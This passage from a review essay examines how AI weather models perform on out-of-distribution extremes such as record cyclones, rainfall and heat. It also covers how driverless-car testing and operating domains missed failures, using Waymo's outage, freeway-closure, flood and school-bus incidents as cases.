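Forecasters usually want to know the range of possible weather, so they produce many forecasts for the same days. Meteorologists call any such set of forecasts an ensemble, even when a single network produced all of it. Forecasters can start one model from slightly different states, because nobody knows the present weather exactly, or use a model that randomly samples a possible next state at each step. The spread of these forecasts describes the range of possible weather, while disagreement between separately trained networks suggests that the training data did not fully determine what the networks learned.

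Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's FGN, combine separately trained networks that each produce many forecasts. The total spread of these forecasts doesn't show how much the networks differ from one another. Suppose the average forecasts of FGN's four networks for a storm's peak wind are 48, 50, 52 and 54 metres per second, which have a variance of 5, and the forecasts within each network have a variance of 20. The variance of all the forecasts together is 25. It would also be 25 if all four averages were 51 and the variance within each network were 25.

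The spread can also be too narrow. In physics-based models, tiny differences between starting states grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which is the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned models lack this effect, because small differences grow slowly in them and at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. They trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather, a learned model, came closer to the butterfly effect with 1-hour steps than with 24-hour steps, but its forecasts were then useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Larger starting differences grew much as they do in physics-based models, so the problem mainly affects sets of forecasts that start almost identically.

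### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data of a learned model, FourCastNet, and then tested it on real storms of the strongest kind. They measured strength by the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and made several versions of the data from 1979 to 2015:

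- **Full:** all the data.
- **No strong cyclones:** without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. This removed a quarter of the data.
- **Random removal:** equally small, but with all the strong cyclones kept.
- **One basin removed:** without strong cyclones in either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version, with different random starting weights. The test set was the 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

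One of these storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The networks trained on the full data forecast this strengthening about a day late, and nearly all of their 255 forecasts reached pressures below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would first weaken and then slowly regain strength. The pressure in all 255 of their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days.

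The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast began before the storm had reached 988 hPa, these networks predicted some strengthening on the first day and then very little. When it began after that point, they predicted that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in their training data. The networks trained with data removed at random did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller training set did not cause these errors.

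Sun and colleagues emphasise that nothing in these forecasts signalled the error. All five networks shared it, so neither averaging them nor adding more starting states would have helped. The starting states were also unusually close together, because the researchers had shrunk the differences between them to a tenth of their original size. Ordinary tests would not have exposed the gap, since all the networks did about equally well on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms. A check against physics would also have missed it, because the forecasts violated the expected balance between wind and pressure near a storm's centre whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones.

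The networks did much better when the training data lacked strong storms from only one basin. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in that basin, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on the full data. The networks must therefore have applied some of what they had learned from storms in other oceans. Training on equally deep lows outside the tropics was not enough, since the data without strong cyclones still contained many of them. Those lows get their energy differently from tropical cyclones and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

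### Dubai's rainfall

On 16 April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The largest amount for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways a model could predict a record-breaking event. It could extrapolate from weaker events in the same place, or it could use translocation, which draws on events of the same kind that were at least as strong but happened elsewhere. Translocation was possible here because the training data contained many comparable storms in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

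To find out which it was, they capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in all similar storms outside the Dubai area, left the data for Dubai unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the result. The new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

This is good evidence that storms elsewhere affect the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because capping the rainfall left the winds and moisture of strong storms in the data, paired with too little rain. The extra training therefore taught the model a false upper limit, which even a model that could extrapolate might have learned. Removing the storms and retraining from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for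 GraphCast.

They also examined five of the heaviest rainstorms from 2020 to 2023, which each brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours. The training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. This is partly due to smoothing, and the rarity of such storms may also contribute. If a model forecasts a band of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, the usual training score penalises it twice, once for the rain that did not fall and once for the rain it missed. The model can reduce this penalty by smoothing the forecast, which spreads the rain over a wider area. A third model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, so smoothing probably caused much of the earlier error, rather than a lack of examples.

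For the coverage assumption, these results mean that a training set can cover a condition in a place where it has never occurred. But a developer has to know which events elsewhere are similar enough, and the deep lows outside the tropics show that a match on one number is not enough to establish this.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested learned models on many records at once. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Counting twice a day, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

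Most of the learned models beat HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on all the data for 2020. But on record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time, and the results for 2018 were similar. This reversal does not show in average scores because records are rare, with heat records making up about 0.09% of all combinations of place and time.

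The learned models forecast too few records, and the values they forecast were not extreme enough. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near the old record. If a forecast could never exceed the old record, a temperature 3°C above that record would produce an error of at least 3°C. HRES had much less of this bias.

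Comparing models only on days when records were broken can distort the results. A forecaster who always added 3°C would do well on record-hot days and badly on the rest. Even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would be too low on record-hot days. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, and they counted false alarms as well as misses. HRES did better on both tests. Its advantage was also largest at short lead times, when there is less uncertainty to average over, so averaging is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

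They conclude that the learned models tend to make errors on the same events, because the models' forecasts of records are correlated. The models' shared bias is more convincing evidence than this correlation, which is weak on its own because two accurate models would also forecast the same records.

The number of records depends on the reference data. When Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's own analysis of the weather instead of ERA5 to identify records in 2020, the count of wind records rose from 53,345 to 338,235. Many of the extra records probably reflect that analysis's finer detail rather than unusual weather. HRES also performed best in this comparison.

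### Probabilistic forecasts of 178 cyclones

The models in that comparison each give a single forecast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models that each produce many: GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN. They compared them with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecasting system, on 125 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. Each forecast began about 12 hours before the cyclone's first recorded wind measurement and covered 15 days.

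To score the predicted paths, they turned each set of forecast positions into a probability map and checked the probability it gave to the storm's real position. They could do this for 147 of the storms, because the others had too few forecasts with an identifiable cyclone.

| Learned model | Years | Storms scored | Better than IFS-ENS on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
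| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

FGN and the operational GenCast placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately than IFS-ENS. In both models, stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as consistently as in ECMWF's analysis. But their peak winds were too weak, and their ensemble spread did not correctly represent the uncertainty.

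These gains are compatible with the failures on records because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues tested whether forecasts reached the right temperature or wind speed where a record was broken, while Chalumeau and colleagues found their clearest gains in predicting a cyclone's location. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which can be ordinary even when the storm is extreme, and the networks trained without strong cyclones also predicted paths well. The two studies broadly agree on wind strength.

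The cyclones were also less unusual. To be included, a storm needed peak winds of only 64 knots, the threshold for a Category 1 hurricane, and the training data contain decades of such storms. Neither study shows how probabilistic models do on record-breaking weather. They may do better than models that make a single forecast, because they don't have to average over different outcomes. If the wind is equally likely to reach 20 or 40 metres per second, the single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 30, whereas a probabilistic model can produce both values. But Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to remain, because the training data are the same.

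Forecast peak winds are too weak partly because of those data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the operational models produced storms about as strong as ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's analysis. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes a newer model that was also trained on historical records of cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models issued at least a day later, so weak winds are not inevitable in learned models.

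This model can produce up to 1,000 forecasts at a time. If an outcome has a 1% probability, a set of 50 independent forecasts has a 39% chance of including it, and a set of 1,000 will almost certainly include it. But a larger set helps only if the model gives the outcome roughly the right probability. The networks trained without strong cyclones made 5,100 forecasts of Category 5 storms, and none reached the lowest observed pressures. The few that reached 970 hPa did so because the calculation had become unstable.

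### Few events and no control

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies. Learned models mostly did better on temperature extremes and cyclone paths, while physics-based models tended to do better on the intensity of events. The evidence on rainfall extremes was mixed. Fewer studies covered record-breaking events, but their results favoured the physics-based models.

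Studies of a single event can favor either learned or physics-based models. For the freeze that hit Texas in February 2021, one study in the review found that a learned model matched a physics-based one a day ahead but did worse a week ahead. Another found that two other learned models beat HRES at several lead times. The findings can both be right because the studies compared different models, but they provide little evidence of how the models would perform in the next freeze.

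There are also few events to learn from. Only 20 storms in six years met the definition of Category 5 in the cyclone experiment. The records in 2020 were far more numerous but not independent, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells. The rarity of an event is also hard to establish. Sun and colleagues estimated that rainfall like Dubai's occurs once in 154 years, with a 90% interval from 38 to 140,000 years.

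Observational studies also lack a control group, so when a model underestimates a record, the forecast error alone is not enough to tell whether the cause is missing examples, smoothing or flaws in the reanalysis. The cyclone experiment could isolate the effect of missing examples because the researchers changed only the training data.

A climate model can simulate as many rare events as computing time allows. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of output from a simplified climate model, then used it to simulate 50,000 summers. They compared its week-long heatwaves with those in 50,000 summers simulated by the climate model itself. The network got the frequency wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade.

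The network was still useful as a guide. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 simulations with the climate model and repeatedly used the network to forecast which ones were heading towards a heatwave. They copied the promising runs, dropped others and corrected the probabilities for this selection, much as in importance sampling. The resulting estimates were accurate for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. Because the climate model produced every simulation, the network's errors made the search less efficient but did not bias the estimates. They still describe heatwaves in the climate model, which may be more or less frequent than real ones.

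### El Niño forecasts in a warmer climate

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, also used simulations, because nobody can yet observe the climate of the late 21st century. They studied forecasts of El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of an irregular cycle in the tropical Pacific. Each network took three months of data on sea temperature, upper-ocean heat and wind, and estimated the probability of four phases of the cycle for each of the next 24 months.

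They trained three ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climates. The training data started in 1850 and ended in 1949 for the first ensemble, 2024 for the second and 2098 for the third. They then tested all three on separate simulations running to 2098. The inputs excluded the average warming, so the main change was in how strongly temperatures and winds varied around the average.

From about 2040, disagreement rose along with the networks' errors. Both rose more in the two ensembles whose training data ended before then, as expected if disagreement reflects missing data. The networks also predicted noise, an estimate of how uncertain the outcome was, but this was a much less reliable sign of error. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the predicted noise fell slightly while the errors grew. Someone who monitored only the predicted noise would have missed the problem, or even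 concluded that El Niño had become easier to forecast.

Disagreement was still a poor measure of the size of the errors. It rose most in forecasts for the next few months, but errors grew more relative to the rise in disagreement in forecasts five to ten months ahead. Forecasts that started from La Niña worsened most, but disagreement rose about equally for every starting phase. McAfee and Barnes therefore recommend using disagreement to detect a harmful change in the inputs, not to predict the size of the resulting error. Disagreement would also fail to reveal a change that didn't show in the inputs. If warming altered how the ocean responds to wind, but winds and temperatures stayed within their familiar patterns, the networks could keep agreeing while their forecasts got worse.

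## Case reports from automated driving

The developer of a driverless car can keep it off the road in a storm, whereas a weather model has to forecast in all weather. The car's operating domain specifies the conditions in which it is designed to drive. Under the standard industry definition, which *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes, the domain can restrict the weather, area and time of day, and can require certain kinds of road or traffic.

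Their own example is a self-parking car. Its list of conditions divides rain into three bands (below 0.25 cm per hour, 0.25 to 0.77, and above 0.77), fog into five bands by visibility, speed into three, snow into three, outdoor light into five, and the car's own lights into two.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers turn such a list into a test. A logical scenario sets ranges for some of the parameters. For example, a rainy night has a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and rainfall above zero. A concrete scenario then fixes a starting value for each parameter, such as 11 p.m. and 0.5 cm of rain per hour.

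The parking list has 21 bands, and five well-chosen tests could include every one of them at least once. But the bands form 1,350 combinations, so at least 1,345 would remain untested. Some of these are impossible or harmless. Others matter a great deal, because conditions can be safe separately and dangerous together. A car's braking distance is roughly

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the car detects pedestrians 25 metres away. At 60 km/h on a dry road with friction 0.8, it stops in 18 metres. At 30 km/h on a wet road with friction 0.4, it stops in 9. At 60 km/h on the wet road it needs 35 metres and hits the pedestrian, although it passed a test at that speed and a test on that surface.

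Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also learn combined limits from simulated runs. In one range of light, fog and sun angle, for example, their rules accept speeds up to about 44 km/h and reject higher ones. (The printed rules still need work, since another rule accepts some speeds above 57 km/h in the same conditions.)

### Adding frequencies and combinations

Even a complete list of combinations would not show how often each one occurs, which affects the failure rate, as it did for the walking robot in the office and the restaurant kitchen. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, therefore assigns a probability distribution to the operating domain and draws the tests from it. Developers specify how common each condition is overall and write formulas for how the conditions depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.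 The formulas are essential because the overall frequencies don't determine how often conditions occur together. If 10% of trips are in rain and 30% are in the dark, the share in both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and would be 3% if rain and darkness were independent.

This closes the gap in frequencies if someone can supply the numbers. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, whose surroundings are probably easier to describe than a city street.

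Christensen and colleagues address the combinations. They argue that experts can often give a range for each parameter but can hardly define in advance how the parameters interact, so they build the domain from recordings. Each distinct recorded condition $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition $x$, the combined score is

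$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big).$$

A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which the developer sets using held-out recordings. If two recorded conditions give a new condition values of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest give it 0, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The method also narrows the bell curves until the domain excludes every recorded condition known to lie outside it.

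If the recordings contain fast driving on dry roads and slow driving on wet ones, fast driving on wet roads can fall outside the domain, even though the speed and the road wetness are each within their recorded ranges. Unlike Wiesbrock's method, this one sets the boundary without accounting for how often a condition occurred. Neither method can account for a parameter that nobody recorded or modelled.

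### Crash rates in modelled traffic

An early attempt to turn a distribution of traffic into an accident probability came from O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. Their method works as follows:

1. Train several networks to imitate the drivers in videos of US highway traffic. Fit a distribution to the networks' weights, so that each draw produces slightly different drivers.
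2. Draw drivers, starting positions and speeds, run the car under test among them, and record how close in time it came to a collision.
3. Take the most dangerous scenes, typically the worst 1% to 20%, and shift the sampling towards scenes like them. Repeat this several times.
4. Draw a final set of scenes and use importance sampling to convert the share of dangerous ones back to a probability in ordinary traffic.

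The ensemble here supplies varied drivers for the sampled range, and its disagreement is not used as an alarm. If a dangerous event occurs in one scene in 100,000, plain sampling needs roughly ten million scenes to estimate its probability to within about 10%. The adaptive method was 2 to 20 times as fast, so it would need between 500,000 and five million.

O'Kelly and colleagues write that the result is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. Their videos show only human drivers, so they don't show how people drive around a driverless car.

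Small changes to the modelled drivers can greatly change the simulated crash rate. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), simulated human drivers whose random variation followed a normal distribution had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, when about 70 would be expected at the real rate of about two per million miles. With a distribution that makes large deviations more common, the simulated rate was 3.1 per million miles, which was statistically compatible with the real rate.

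*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error so that the mix of crashes fits real statistics. Because the simulator is fitted to these statistics, a good match with them does not test it. The method also assumes that the crash rate due to an error is proportional to the error's probability. This would be wrong for crashes that need two independent errors at once, because doubling both probabilities would quadruple the crash rate.

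Researchers have also applied such simulators to driving software. *TeraSim* (2025) estimates that the planning software of Autoware, an open-source system, would have 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles when given perfect information about its surroundings. That is over 2,000 times the human rate, but there is no observed rate to check the estimate against.

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes crash data from real driving, covering 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, and compares its crashes with human benchmarks. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) does the same for the first 56.7 million miles. No developer appears to have published a simulated crash estimate together with the rate it later observed for the same cars on the same roads. Without both figures, outsiders cannot check these forecasts as OpenAI checked its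 forecasts for ChatGPT.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this approach had worked in smaller outages, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

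The difference was that many cars needed help at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this delay, however many dark signals the car crossed, because the wait depends on requests from other cars. Sharing a queue also breaks the assumption, used in the bounds for clean test records, that runs are independent.

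Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator gives a timeline that fits this explanation. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests rose well above their usual volume, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The number of stops is not a failure rate for dark signals, because some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

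The city's transport agency described the consequences in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance's arrival by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

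Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city's records contain at least four such incidents. SFMTA considers its own count too low because staff put the emergency before paperwork, but it acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. There had been a smaller warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response.

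Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to ask, as ABC7 News reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). These changes should help in another power cut, but would help less if the cars needed assistance for another reason, such as rubble in the road. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

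### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025, after millions of freeway miles around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025). The company knew that construction might be a problem, since one of its engineering directors had pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reported at the launch in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo has not published a list of the closures it tested, so we can only infer the gap in its tests from what happened next.

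*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes 13 entries into construction zones. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second fault requires a closure and another hazard at the same time. Because the seven Bay Area cars ran the same kind of software on the same day, their entries are closer to one independent observation than to seven.

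Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

The problem came back in November, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 and another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on a different freeway. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from all Californian freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway service elsewhere and filed another recall. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo was still working on the remedy on 20 November and reported no collisions or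 injuries in the closed-lane events. Any tests Waymo ran before resuming in June probably did not represent the closures its cars met in November.

These reports show that a gap existed, but not how large it was. Thirteen entries would mean a failure rate of 13% if the cars encountered 100 closures in April and May, but 0.013% if they encountered 100,000. Waymo has not published the number of closures. The number of recalls does not reveal the number of gaps in Waymo's tests, because a car that copes with an untested condition produces no recall. The crash record does not settle the matter either, because closures can be rare enough to have almost no effect on an average over 170.7 million miles, most of which the cars drove before freeway service was widely available.

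### Flooded roads and school buses

A system can detect a dangerous condition and still respond badly to it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio encountered flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and kept driving. WSOC-TV reported in *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) that the flood swept it into a creek. An ensemble's alarm about the water would have added little, because the car had already detected it.

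The recall again involves a combination of two conditions, flooding and faster roads. On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of such floods. This reduces risk without changing how the cars drive, but only if Waymo can predict the floods. In May, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets, CBS News reported.

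An automated car can fail in familiar road conditions after its software changes. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses set off again while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software could wrongly treat a car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. Testing only the previous version would have missed the fault, even with a perfect sample of road conditions. Waymo updated the software in November 2025. According to The Straits Times, the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it.
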